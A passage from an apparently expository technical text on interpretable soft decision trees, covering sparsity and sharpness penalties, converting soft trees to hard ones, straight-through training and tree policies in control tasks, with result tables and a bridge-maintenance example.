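If an applicant has a probability of 0.91 in one leaf, the route to that leaf explains the prediction almost completely. No single route does this for an applicant spread evenly over three leaves. The entropy ranks the first applicant as better, but the sample penalty gives the second a better (lower) value, only because the fourth leaf is almost empty.

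The lack of a bound also affects the gradient. In a tree with one gate, the derivative of the sample penalty with respect to the score is 1 − 2p, which approaches −1 as the output p approaches 1. The push from the prediction loss contains the factor p(1 − p), so it approaches 0. Suppose the penalty has a strength of 0.1, a gate sends an applicant the wrong way with an output of 0.999, and the other side would reduce the loss by 2. The penalty's push toward the wrong side is about 0.1, while the prediction loss's corrective push is only 0.002. Bertsimas and colleagues also used weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, and stopped training early, both of which limit how large the scores can become.

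If every input has the same path probabilities, the sample penalty and the cross-entropy version of the balancing penalty are exact opposites, so at equal strength they have no net effect on a gate that ignores its inputs. To push the gate out of this state, the programmer has to make the balancing penalty stronger than the sample penalty.

### Trees trained with and without the sample penalty

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the sample penalty on their intensive-care data, training five full trees at each depth and averaging the AUC.

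| Depth | AUC without the penalty | AUC with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.91% | 70.76% |
| 6 | 71.01% | 71.42% |
| 8 | 71.61% | 73.28% |
| 10 | 72.73% | 73.45% |

With the sample penalty, the average rose at every depth, although the gain at depth 6 is not much larger than the variation between individual trees. Bertsimas and colleagues display gates from a depth-4 tree that learned much the same split without the penalty and different splits with it. They suggest that the unpenalised tree behaves like an ensemble of nearly identical classifiers. If so, the penalty may have improved the predictions by making the gates divide the data in different ways, as they would in an ordinary decision tree.

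For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each gate contained a small image filter like those in neural networks. The concentration of path probabilities was also measured, as the share of images for which the few most probable leaves held at least half of the total probability.

| Depth | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Leaves counted | Share of images without | Share of images with |
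|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.62% | 60.58% | top 5 of 16 | 10% | 85% |
| 6 | 65.47% | 65.77% | top 15 of 64 | 7% | 86% |
| 8 | 67.54% | 66.14% | top 50 of 256 | 44% | 83% |

The accuracies come from the best single tree of each kind. Accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across repeated training runs of similar trees, so the difference at depth 6 could easily be chance. The gain at depth 4 and the loss at depth 8 are larger, so the penalty seems to help small trees more than large ones.

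The rise from 10 to 85 per cent is large, but the tree is still far from using a single path for each image. An image counts as concentrated if five leaves each have a path probability of 0.1. The top leaf might then hold only a tenth of the total probability, and its prediction could differ by as much as 0.9 from the averaged prediction, which is the one Bertsimas and colleagues scored. At depth 8, a reader might have to follow 50 paths to account for half of one prediction.

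Their diagrams of the intensive-care trees also show the problem of crowded gates. Each gate weighs all 14 risk factors, but the diagram lists at most three with large weights, such as temperature or sodium level. If several of the omitted weights point the same way, a patient can go left even though the listed features all point right.

### Removing features from the gates

The usual way to make splits sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the gate weights to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ. The root of the loan tree, with weights of 1.5 and −0.8, contributes 2.3λ. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero at the same rate. With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, it takes 0.001 off a weight at each update, whether the weight is 0.8 or 0.008. The smaller weight reaches zero in eight steps unless the prediction loss pushes it the other way more strongly. An L2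 penalty, which adds up the squares instead, takes only 0.000016 off the smaller weight at the first step and less at each later step, so it shrinks weights but rarely removes features.

Ordinary gradient descent tends to leave L1-penalised weights close to zero but not exactly zero. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* therefore treats weights below a small threshold as zero after training. It does not penalise the biases, because they act as the split thresholds. A gate whose weights are all zero then sends every input the same way, according to the sign of its bias, and can be deleted.

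An L1 penalty reduces the number of features per gate, but the gates may all use different ones. Blanquero, Carrizosa and colleagues (2019), in *Sparsity in Optimal Randomized Classification Trees*, separate local sparsity (few features in each split) from global sparsity (few features in the whole tree). They use the L1 penalty for local sparsity and the L∞ penalty, which adds up only each feature's largest absolute weight across all gates, for global sparsity. Suppose income has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 at three gates. The L1 penalty is 1.5 and the L∞ penalty is 0.6, so using income at another gate adds nothing to the L∞ penalty as long as its absolute weight there stays below 0.6. If the three weights belonged to three different features, both penalties would be 1.5. The L∞ penalty therefore suits a lender who wants to ask applicants for fewer documents, while a reader who has to follow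 one gate at a time is better served by the L1 penalty.

Blanquero and colleagues tested small trees, with one gate for two-class problems and three gates for the rest, and averaged ten runs. On a credit-approval data set with 37 features, the L1 penalty removed 97 per cent of the features, leaving one, and accuracy rose from 84.1 to 86.7 per cent. On the Wine data, which has three classes of wine and 13 measurements, the average gate ignored 15 per cent of the features without a penalty and 64 per cent with a fairly strong one, while accuracy rose from 96.6 to 98.2 per cent. With the strongest penalty, the average gate ignored 90 per cent of the features, and accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent.

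They also prove that above a certain penalty strength, a tree with every weight at zero is a stationary point, where training can stop, because moving any weight slightly away from zero would add more to the penalty than it could reduce the misclassification term. Such a tree gives every case the same prediction. On German credit data, where 70 per cent of the cases belong to one class, the trees with no features left had an accuracy of 69.5 per cent, against 73.5 per cent with all 48 features. Accuracy alone may not reveal the collapse. In the ozone data, where 97 per cent of the days belong to one class, the empty tree scored 96.7 per cent, slightly more than the 96.5 per cent of the tree that used every feature.

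### How sparsity penalties soften the gates

L1 and L2 penalties both shrink weights, which makes gates softer. If an L1 penalty shrinks the two weights at the root of the loan tree to a fifth of their size and leaves the bias unchanged, the applicant's output drops from 0.80 to 0.61. The gate still uses both features, so it is softer but no sparser. A sharpness penalty has the opposite effect because it rewards large scores, and so does the sample penalty when combined with weight decay.

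Controlling the steepness separately can resolve the conflict, but only if training cannot adjust it. Otherwise, training could divide all the weights and biases by 100 and multiply the steepness by 100, which would cut the L1 penalty to a hundredth without changing any predictions or removing any features. The bridge study avoids this by lowering the temperature on a fixed schedule while the L1 penalty acts on the weights. However, the same L1 strength then has much less effect at the end of training than at the start, because a gate at a temperature of 0.01 can make the same split with weights a hundredth as large as at a temperature of 1.

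Blanquero and colleagues fixed the steepness at 512 and limited the weights to the range from −1 to 1. Splits can still be soft because their gate divides the weighted sum by the number of features. On the German credit data, which has 48 features, a single weight of 1 changes the gate's score by 512/48, or about 10.7, as its feature goes from its minimum to its maximum. If the penalty has shrunk that weight to 0.1, the score changes by only 1.07, and even a gate centred on 0.5 outputs between 0.37 and 0.63. In a diagram, such a sparse gate would look like a clear test of one feature, although every applicant would have a substantial probability of taking either branch.

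One way to reduce the shrinkage is to penalize the number of features rather than the size of their weights. An exact count jumps from 0 to 1 when a weight becomes nonzero and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent. Amaldi, Consolo and Manno (2021), in *On multivariate randomized classification trees*, replace it with smooth approximations such as 1 − e^(−α|w|). With α = 5, the penalty is 0.39 for a weight of 0.1, 0.92 for 0.5 and 0.99 for 1. Doubling a weight from 0.5 to 1 adds only about 0.07, compared with 0.5 under the L1 penalty, so a useful feature can keep a large weight.

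In tests on 24 data sets, the count-based penalties often removed more features than L1 or L∞ at similar accuracy. On Monks-1, a small artificial logic problem, the best count-based penalty removed 49 per cent of the features with 87.8 per cent accuracy, while L1 removed 17 per cent with 87.6 per cent accuracy. On the Ionosphere radar data, L∞ did better, removing 85 per cent of the features with 88.0 per cent accuracy, while the most accurate count-based tree removed 3 per cent with 86.5 per cent accuracy. Amaldi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster with the count-based penalties as their strength increased, so these penalties need more careful tuning.

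*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) makes the penalty independent of the overall size of the weights. The method converts the absolute weights at a gate into shares that add up to 1 and rewards shares that are far from equal. The effective number of features is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. At the loan tree's root, the shares are 0.65 and 0.35, which gives 1.83 effective features. Shrinking both weights to a fifth leaves this number unchanged, so softening the gate does not reduce the penalty.

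Yang used five random starts to compare this penalty with L1 and L2 on the Wine data and on Digits, a set of 64-pixel images of handwritten digits.

| Penalty | Wine: effective features | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 100.0% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| L2 | 8.49 | 100.0% | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Feature concentration | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |

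On Wine, the concentration penalty reduced the average gate to nearly one feature but lowered accuracy by six percentage points, or about two of the 36 test wines. On Digits, the most accurate soft tree was the one with an L2 penalty, but its gates used almost as many features as those of the tree without a penalty. A penalty can therefore improve accuracy without making the splits much easier to read.

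The gates in the Digits tree also vary widely in how many pixels they use, which the average doesn't show. If every gate had the reported mean concentration, each would use about 1.5 pixels. But the mean is 9.06, so some gates must still use the equivalent of two dozen pixels or more. A route through one of those gates is not much easier to follow than before.

Yang argues that people inspect the same model that makes the predictions, because nobody converts the tree into a simpler one afterwards. This is true of the whole tree, but an explanation based on one route would still describe a different model, because Yang kept the steepness at 1, did not measure sharpness, and scored a prediction that blends all the leaves. Yang checked for gates that had lost all their weight and found none, but the threshold was a total weight of 0.00000001. A gate with a total weight of 0.01 and no bias would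 pass that check and still output about 0.5 for almost everyone.

Yang's results on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart fit the expected conflict between small weights and sharp decisions. In the run Yang reports in detail, the unpenalised tree and the tree with the concentration penalty succeeded in every test episode, while the L1 tree succeeded in 90 per cent and the L2 tree in 46.7 per cent. The L2 tree also used slightly more effective features than the unpenalised one. Softer gates would explain the lower success rates, but a single run without sharpness measurements cannot confirm this.

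### Choosing features outside the loss

Some methods avoid the conflict by not penalizing the soft tree's weights. Amaldi, Consolo and Gandini (2026), in *Soft classification trees*, first train a soft tree that predicts from a single leaf, reached by following the more probable branch at each gate. They then build the equivalent hard tree and simplify it by integer linear programming, an exact search over yes-or-no choices such as whether a gate may use a feature. The search can set weights to exactly zero and remove whole gates, and softness is no longer an issue because the tree is already hard. They describe tests on 20 data sets but do not give the results. If a lender uses the simplified tree, that tree's accuracy is what matters, and the soft tree's accuracy is only a guide to it.

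*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) chooses the feature for each split during training. Each node scores every feature and converts the scores into shares with entmax, a function that gives low-scoring features a share of exactly zero. The node predicts with the top feature alone, but the gradient is computed as if the node had used all the shares. Every split therefore tests a single feature throughout training. The drawback is that the gradient belongs to a slightly different model from the one making the predictions.

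### Setting the strengths

Bertsimas and colleagues used an automated search to choose the penalty strengths that gave the lowest loss on held-out data. That criterion does not measure readability, so the search may select a weak penalty even when a stronger one would reduce accuracy only slightly. For a tree that people will read, a better rule is to choose the strongest penalties that keep accuracy within an agreed margin, measured with the same read-out that the explanation uses. Accuracy will not reveal every fault, so the programmer also has to inspect the gates and leaves.

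| Control | What it rewards | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High steepness | Outputs near 0 or 1 | Gates saturate before they have learned a useful split | Gates barely change during training, and accuracy stays low |
| Entropy penalty | Most of each input's path probability in one leaf | It fixes accidental early leanings or sends every input to the same leaf | Entropy is low, but accuracy is poor or many leaves are empty |
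| Sample penalty | Path probabilities far from uniform | It empties some leaves without settling on one | The penalty keeps falling while the top leaf's share stays small |
| L1 penalty | Small weights, and so fewer features per gate | It softens the gates and, if too strong, removes every feature | Outputs cluster around 0.5, or every input gets the same prediction |
| L∞ penalty | Few features in the whole tree | Each gate may use all the features that remain | The tree needs little data, but its gates are still long |
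| Approximate feature count | Few non-zero weights | Useful features disappear as the strength rises | Held-out accuracy drops sharply between neighbouring settings |
| Feature concentration | A dominant feature at each gate | It ignores softness and can leave some gates crowded | The average looks good, but single gates use dozens of features or output about 0.5 |
| Integer programming on the hard tree | Fewer features and gates | The simplified tree departs from the trained one | The two trees disagree on held-out cases |

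## Converting the soft tree to a hard one and measuring what is lost

Penalties can bring a soft tree close to an ordinary decision tree, but every leaf still has some influence on every prediction. A lender who wants a diagram in which each applicant follows one path has to convert the soft tree to a hard one after training. The hard tree is a different model, and it may be much less accurate.

### One path, one feature, one label

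*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. It changes the tree in three ways, any of which can alter a prediction. Each gate sends the whole input to its more probable side, each gate keeps only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and each leaf replaces its distribution with its most probable outcome.

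Restricting the loan applicant to one path changes the prediction from default to repayment, as the top-leaf read-out did. But the hard tree does not always end at the leaf with the highest path probability. Suppose the root sends an applicant right with a probability of 0.6, the right child favours one of its leaves with 0.55, and the left child favours one of its leaves with 0.9. The hard tree takes the more probable side at each gate and reaches a leaf with a path probability of 0.33 (0.6 × 0.55), but a leaf on the left has 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9). An explanation based on the top leaf would then describe a path that the hard tree does not take. The two are certain to agree only when the hard tree's leaf holds more than half of the total path probability.

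Keeping one feature per gate affects a different group of applicants. The root of the loan tree weighs income by 1.5 and debt by −0.8, with a bias of 0.2. Without debt, its test becomes "income above −0.13" in standardised units, which makes the diagram easier to read but can change an applicant's path. An applicant with an income of 0.3 and a debt of 1.0 has a full score of −0.15 and goes left because of the debt, where both leaves predict default. Without the debt term, the score is 0.65, so the applicant goes right and may get the loan.

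The most important feature does not always have the largest weight, since weights depend on units. If income were in pounds and debt in thousands of pounds, the weight on income would be tiny even if income mattered a great deal. Standardising the features removes this problem at the root gate, but only part of the data reaches each lower gate, so a feature's average there may not be zero. If the applicants who reach a gate have an average standardised debt of 1, the debt term lowers their scores by 0.8 on average. Deleting the term leaves the income threshold at −0.13, whereas replacing it with its average would move the threshold to 0.4.

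Replacing the leaf distributions with labels can simplify the tree further. Both leaves under the left child predict default, so the lender can delete the gate above them without changing any prediction. But the label "no default" does not show whether the risk at a leaf was 10 per cent or 1 per cent. A lender who sets interest rates by risk, or might later adopt a stricter threshold, should keep the distributions, which do not make the paths harder to follow.

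### Measuring the loss

The difference in accuracy between the two trees is the simplest measure, but it can be small even when many predictions change. Suppose the lender tests both trees on 1,000 applicants whose outcomes are known.

| | Hard tree right | Hard tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree right | 790 | 60 |
| Soft tree wrong | 50 | 100 |

Hardening the tree lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, from 85 to 84 per cent, but changes the verdict for 110 applicants, so the hard tree's fidelity to the soft one is 89 per cent. If the lender decides with the soft tree and shows applicants the hard one, the explanation contradicts the decision for about one applicant in nine. If the lender uses the hard tree for both purposes, the explanation always matches the decision, and the relevant accuracy is 84 per cent.

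The 110 cases are also worth examining individually. If they are mostly people with high debts, the deleted debt terms are a likely cause. Making the three changes one at a time and measuring agreement after each would show which change causes the loss. A large loss from the first change means the gates were too soft, and a large loss from the second means they used too many features. The programmer can then strengthen the corresponding penalty and train again.

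When the output is a number, the equivalent measures are the change in average error and the typical distance between the two trees' outputs. Control tasks also require comparing the trees' total reward over whole episodes, because each action affects the situations that follow. A hard tree that agrees with the soft tree in 99 per cent of situations may still make one early mistake that leads to situations the soft tree never encountered. Measuring agreement only on the soft tree's own episodes would miss the effects of that mistake.

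### Why a better soft tree can harden into a worse one

*From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* (Zeng, Yao and colleagues, 2021) studied the first of the three changes by itself. It defines hardening as using only the leaf with the greatest path probability. The main test was a staircase function with one input, x, between 0 and 1. The correct output is 0 in the first quarter of that range, 1 in the second, 2 in the third and 3 in the last. A hard tree of depth 2 can reproduce this exactly by splitting at 0.5, then at 0.25 and 0.75, so any error would come from training or hardening, not from the size of the tree.

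They trained a soft tree of this depth, with a constant at each leaf and a steepness of 1. After about 15,000 iterations, it reached a local optimum, where any small change increases the loss. Training oscillated there between about 20,000 and 30,000 iterations, then moved to a better optimum on a wide plateau. The soft tree's loss generally fell throughout, but the hard tree's loss rose at around 20,000 iterations and dropped sharply at around 30,000. Someone watching only the soft tree's loss could therefore have stopped training while the hard tree was getting worse.

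The starting values mattered a great deal. Zeng and colleagues tried four arrangements: (1) random values everywhere, (2) leaves fixed at the correct values with random gates, (3) leaves started near the correct values with random gates, and (4) gates started near the correct splits with random leaves. Only the last reached the best possible result. This is a serious limitation even for a tree with three gates, because in practice nobody knows the correct splits in advance. Of the first two arrangements, the one with the better soft tree produced a much worse hard tree.

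Two trees with one gate each show how such a reversal can happen. The first has leaf values of −8.5 and 11.5 and a gate score of 0.8(x − 0.5). Its gate output rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so its blended prediction rises in an almost straight line from about −0.5 to 3.5. This follows the staircase closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.08. The second tree has leaf values of 0.5 and 2.5 and an extremely sharp gate at 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. Hardening changes the first tree's predictions to −8.5 and 11.5 and raises its error to about 81, while the second tree's error stays at 0.25.

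Such extreme values are impossible in classification, where every leaf holds probabilities between 0 and 1 and only the winning label counts. Zeng and colleagues accordingly say that hardening works well for classification and poorly for regression. This fits Frosst and Hinton's finding that averaging over the leaves improved accuracy only slightly. But Frosst and Hinton's trees kept all the pixels at each gate, so their result does not show that classification trees can also safely lose most of their features.

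The soft and hard trees performed more alike at gate steepness values of 3 and 5 than at 1. But at the higher values, the loss surface near the local optimum had both steep curves and large plateaus, whereas at 1 each optimum had only one of these problems. A very steep soft tree closely approximates a hard tree, which makes it almost as difficult to train by gradient descent.

Two other remedies failed on this problem. Frosst and Hinton's balance penalty, which does not discourage blending, produced a good soft tree but a much worse hard one. One-Stage Tree, which keeps the tree's structure discrete during training, produced soft and hard trees that performed alike, but both were poor.

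Zeng and colleagues found similar problems in larger trees with linear formulas at the leaves. In one experiment, they trained groups of trees of depth 5, 6 and 7 on resampled data from a cubic curve with a gap in the middle. As depth increased, the soft trees agreed more closely with one another inside the gap, while their hardened versions agreed less. Agreement among soft trees therefore doesn't show that their hard versions can be trusted there. In another experiment, soft trees trained on different splits of the same data looked much alike, but their hardened versions varied a lot. A change in the training sample that barely affected the soft tree's predictions could therefore give a reader a very different diagram.

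These are all small artificial problems, and they show that the loss can occur but not how often. They do support the rule that, if people will use the hard tree, the programmer should compare training runs and choose the stopping point by the hard tree's performance on held-out data.

### Hardened trees in control tasks

Much larger losses appear in reinforcement learning, where a program called a policy is trained to choose actions step by step that increase its total reward. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained soft trees on five standard control tasks, then hardened them into trees with one feature per split. The tasks include CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps, and Acrobot, which requires swinging up a jointed arm. Each average comes from five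 training runs with five test episodes each, and higher is better.

| Task | Soft tree, validation | Soft tree, test | Hardened tree, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −89 | −77 | −205 |
| Lunar Lander | −91 | −124 | −221 |
| Mountain Car | −4 | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −295 | −310 | −1,343 |

Marton and colleagues measure the loss by comparing the trained soft tree's validation reward with the hardened tree's test reward. On Acrobot, this reward falls from −89 to −205. Comparing the test rewards of both trees is a fairer measure of the effect of hardening, and it gives a slightly larger fall, from −77 to −205. The soft tree had not learned Mountain Car before it was hardened, so the small loss on that task does not show that hardening succeeded.

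CartPole and Acrobot resemble classification because the policy chooses among a few fixed actions, yet the loss was severe in both. Conversion had removed the policy's extra paths and most of its features, and its mistakes could accumulate over an episode. Marton and colleagues did not test the changes separately, so their results cannot show which contributed most to the loss.

The hardened trees were easy to read because hardening had removed most of the policy. A full tree of depth 7 has 255 nodes, including leaves, but the hardened trees averaged 16.5 after redundant paths were removed. On Mountain Car, a single split remained. A path is redundant if an earlier test already settles the outcome of a later one, or if a threshold lies outside the feature's possible range. A bias learned for a sum of several features can easily become an out-of-range threshold when only one feature is left.

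The loss also depended on how the soft tree was trained, so two soft trees with the same score can lose very different amounts when hardened. With a second training algorithm, the soft tree again scored 500 on CartPole, but the hardened tree scored only 11.

Distilling a neural network directly into a hard tree can cause a similar loss. On Lunar Lander, where the policy must land a spacecraft gently, distilling a network with a validation reward of 256 produced a tree of depth 5 with a test reward of −197. A tree of depth 8 did somewhat better, at −150. On Mountain Car, distillation caused no loss. The results also vary with the method and the version of the task. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, Paleja and colleagues obtained −285.5 from a tree trained to copy a network's recorded actions. A much smaller tree reached 184.7 when they used DAgger, which repeatedly lets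 the tree act and records what the network would have done in the situations the tree encountered.

Paleja and colleagues also hardened soft trees in six tasks with continuous actions, four of them driving simulations. They compared these trees with their own Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), which use hard splits from the start of training. All the trees in this table have constant leaves.

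| Task | Soft tree | Same tree hardened | ICCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000.0 | 5.0 | 984.0 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 226.4 | −451.6 | 192.4 |
| Lane Keeping | 464.7 | −43,526.0 | 374.2 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 120.9 | 68.1 | 120.5 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1,248.0 | 664.5 | 1,271.7 |
| Figure-8 | 1,033.2 | 322.9 | 1,003.8 |

The soft tree for Inverted Pendulum had only one gate and two leaves. By blending the leaves, it could apply any force between their two values, but the hardened tree could apply only those two. The ICCT nearly matched the soft tree's reward but needed 32 leaves. Training a hard tree directly can preserve most of the performance, but the tree may need to be larger.

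### Using the hard tree during training

A hard tree is difficult to train by gradient descent because its output changes only in jumps. A slight increase in a gate's weight usually leaves every input on the same side of the split, so the gradient is zero. The straight-through method gets around this by making predictions with the hard tree (the forward pass) and updating the weights with the gradient of a soft gate (the backward pass).

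Applied to the root of the loan tree, the method works as follows:

1. Convert the absolute weights of income and debt, 1.5 and 0.8, into shares with the softmax function. The shares are 0.67 and 0.33.
2. Keep the feature with the larger share, income, and ignore debt. The applicant's score is 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.55.
3. Calculate the soft output, σ(1.55), which is about 0.82, and round it to 1. The applicant goes entirely to the right.
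4. Calculate the loss from the single leaf that the applicant reaches.
5. When working out the corrections, leave out the rounding and use the slope of the sigmoid, about 0.14. Treat the choice of feature in the same way, by using the gradient of the shares.

Debt therefore still receives corrections although it played no part in the prediction. If its absolute weight eventually exceeds that of income, the gate switches to debt. In a program, the trick takes one line:

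output = hard + soft − constant copy of soft

The last two terms cancel, so the output equals the hard value. But the program treats the copy as a constant when it calculates the gradient, so only the soft term contributes.

However, the correction is only approximate. For this applicant, the gradient may indicate that raising the root's score would reduce the loss, even though the output is already 1 and cannot rise. The update has no effect on this applicant but may push someone near the boundary to the wrong side. The method removes the mismatch between the trained tree and the displayed one but introduces a mismatch between predictions and gradients.

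ICCTs use this approach to choose both the feature and the branch. Their leaves can also contain short linear formulas, because many control tasks need finely graded actions. One Lunar Lander tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero. During training, the policy explores by varying its actions randomly around the formula's value, but in use it applies the value itself.

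The programmer can trade readability for reward by allowing more features in each formula. With eight leaves, the average reward on Lunar Lander was 190.1 with one feature per formula, 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. A large neural network scored 298.5, and a score above 200 counts as a successful landing. Paleja and colleagues also report that ICCTs outperformed neural networks by 33 per cent on the Multi-Lane Ring, but this compares ICCTs with the average of three networks. They outperformed the best of the three by about 3 per cent.

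Adding random noise to the choices, as the widely used Gumbel-Softmax method does, made the tree lose performance again when it was hardened. On Lunar Lander, noise lowered the score of the tree with two features per leaf from 258.4 to 161.7, and hardening lowered it further to 62.3.

An ICCT's depth is fixed before training, which can leave it with unnecessary branches. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) gives each gate a switch that training can turn off, again using a straight-through gradient. An inactive gate sends every input to the right, so its left branch disappears from the diagram. The resulting trees had as few as one to three leaves. Their rewards on Lunar Lander ranged from 130 to 285, compared with 287 for a network, and training needed more experience to converge. A tree with one leaf has no splits, so its policy is a linear formula.

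### Gradient-trained hard trees on tabular data

GradTree, which Marton develops in his dissertation, applies the straight-through idea to tabular data. Every gate stores a separate threshold for each feature, because a useful threshold for income is meaningless for age. If training switches a gate from income to age and back, the old income threshold is still there. The leaves keep probabilities so that the loss differs between a confident mistake and a narrow one. The tree starts at full size, and after training the program removes branches that no training example reaches.

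Marton compared GradTree with CART and several other methods using the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of actual cases that the model finds. On 22 two-class data sets, GradTree had the best score on 13 and CART on six. For example, GradTree scored 0.658 and CART 0.555 on a small data set about survival after a heart attack. On 14 data sets with more than two classes, CART was best on eight and GradTree on five.

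Deep Neural Decision Trees, which train with soft splits and switch to hard ones for prediction, were practical only on the 16 data sets with at most 12 features. GradTree scored higher on 12 of those. This result favours training with hard splits, but it does not show how much hardening lowers the score, because Marton reports no scores for the soft versions and the two methods build their trees differently.

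GradTree's advantage over CART did not extend to harder data. On 19 larger or more complex two-class data sets, with default settings, CART scored higher on 13, GradTree on five, and they tied on one. CART averaged 0.749 and GradTree 0.725. Marton attributes GradTree's difficulties with many features or classes to the large number of parameters it has to adjust. In the first comparison, GradTree took about 35 seconds to train on average, and CART took less than a second. CART is therefore a sensible first choice for a single tree on a loan file, and GradTree is worth trying when choosing the split that looks best at each step leads to a poor tree.

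Gradually lowering the temperature is also a workable alternative to the straight-through gradient. With default settings on the two-class data, it averaged 0.757, against 0.764 for GradTree. The difference was larger on the data sets with more classes (0.602 against 0.638). Straight-through training with Gumbel noise did much worse on both, at 0.560 and 0.272.

### What SYMPOL keeps and what it gives up

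Methods like GradTree are most useful for control tasks, because CART cannot learn from rewards by gradient descent. Marton and colleagues' SYMPOL uses GradTree as the policy in reinforcement learning. Changing the feature tested at the root can send most situations down different paths, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount, and uses larger batches for each update.

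| Task (test reward) | Neural network | Soft tree | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −124 | −57 | −197 | −150 |
| Mountain Car | 95 | −4 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |

On CartPole, Acrobot and Mountain Car, SYMPOL scored nearly as well as the network. On Lunar Lander, it scored −57 against the network's 241. The soft tree scored lower still, at −124, so SYMPOL's hard splits do not by themselves explain the gap. The ICCT scored 192.4 on the continuous version, so a tree with single-feature splits and constant leaves can come close to a successful landing, although the training algorithm and the available actions were different.

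Marton and colleagues summarise the loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, for which values above 0.8 count as large. The average over the five tasks was 3.126 for hardened soft trees and −0.019 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average is close to zero because gains and losses on individual tasks cancel, with values of 0.468 on Pendulum, 0.370 on Lunar Lander and −1.035 on Mountain Car. These differences reflect variation between validation and test episodes rather than hardening, since SYMPOL uses the same tree before and after. No information loss here means that people read the tree that earned the reward, even if that reward is poor.

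Single-feature splits were better suited to a set of small grid worlds, where the policy can test whether a particular square contains a wall or lava. In one of them, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the neural network scored 0.760. A soft tree also scored 0.953 but fell to 0.381 after hardening.

In another grid world, being able to read the policy in use had a practical benefit. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava never moved. SYMPOL solved the task with a reward of 0.939, but its tree contained only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and nothing that identified the goal. Marton and colleagues concluded from the diagram that the policy would fail in other layouts, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Policies that people could not read behaved the same way. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that included tests for the goal and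 solved the randomised layouts.

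## A worked example: a bridge maintenance rule

When a US highway agency inspects a bridge, it records what share of each element, such as the steel girders, is in each of four condition states. Each year it must choose between doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement. Some agencies combine these shares into a health index, which is a weighted sum, and act when the index falls below a threshold (70 in California). An oblique split also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so bridge engineers already know how to read one.

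In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Seyyed Amirhossein Moayyedi and David Yang trained a soft tree to make this choice and reduced it to a rule with a single split. They lowered the temperature and applied an L1 penalty during training, then hardened the tree, pruned it and tested the result on new simulated bridges.

### A trial on artificial data

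The first experiment with the method used 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes, with 2,000 of the points set aside for the final test. The boundaries between the classes are curved, so a tree needs many straight splits to follow them.

| Model | Size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, single-feature splits | at most 15 internal nodes | 57.10% |
| Ordinary tree, oblique splits | at most 15 internal nodes | 59.75% |
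| Soft tree, temperature fixed at 1 | 63 gates, 445 parameters | 90.35% |
| Neural network | 472 parameters | 97.80% |

The soft tree's lead of 30 points over the ordinary trees is weak evidence for soft splits, because the ordinary trees had less than a quarter as many splits. The comparison with the network is fairer because the two models have about the same number of parameters. The network misclassified 44 of the 2,000 test points, and the soft tree misclassified 193.

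The model with 90.35 per cent accuracy also blends 64 leaves. When Moayyedi and Yang hardened this tree, its accuracy fell to 83.10 per cent, so it classified 145 fewer test points correctly.

### Lowering the temperature during training

Temperature annealing is meant to prevent this loss. Training starts with soft gates, which have useful gradients, and ends with gates so sharp that hardening changes almost nothing. The temperature at stage s of S follows the formula

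T(s) = T₀ · (T_min / T₀)^(s/S)

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 in 100 stages means multiplying it by about 0.955 each time. A gate with a score of 0.05 outputs 0.51 at the start, 0.62 halfway through (when the temperature is 0.1), and 0.993 at the end.

| Temperature | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
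| From 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| From 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

With annealing from 1 to 0.01, the soft and hardened trees differ by 0.05 percentage points, or one test example. A fixed temperature of 0.01 also keeps the two trees close, but both perform poorly because the gates are too steep from the start to learn well. Starting at 100 wastes half the schedule on temperatures above 1, where the gates respond only weakly to their inputs.

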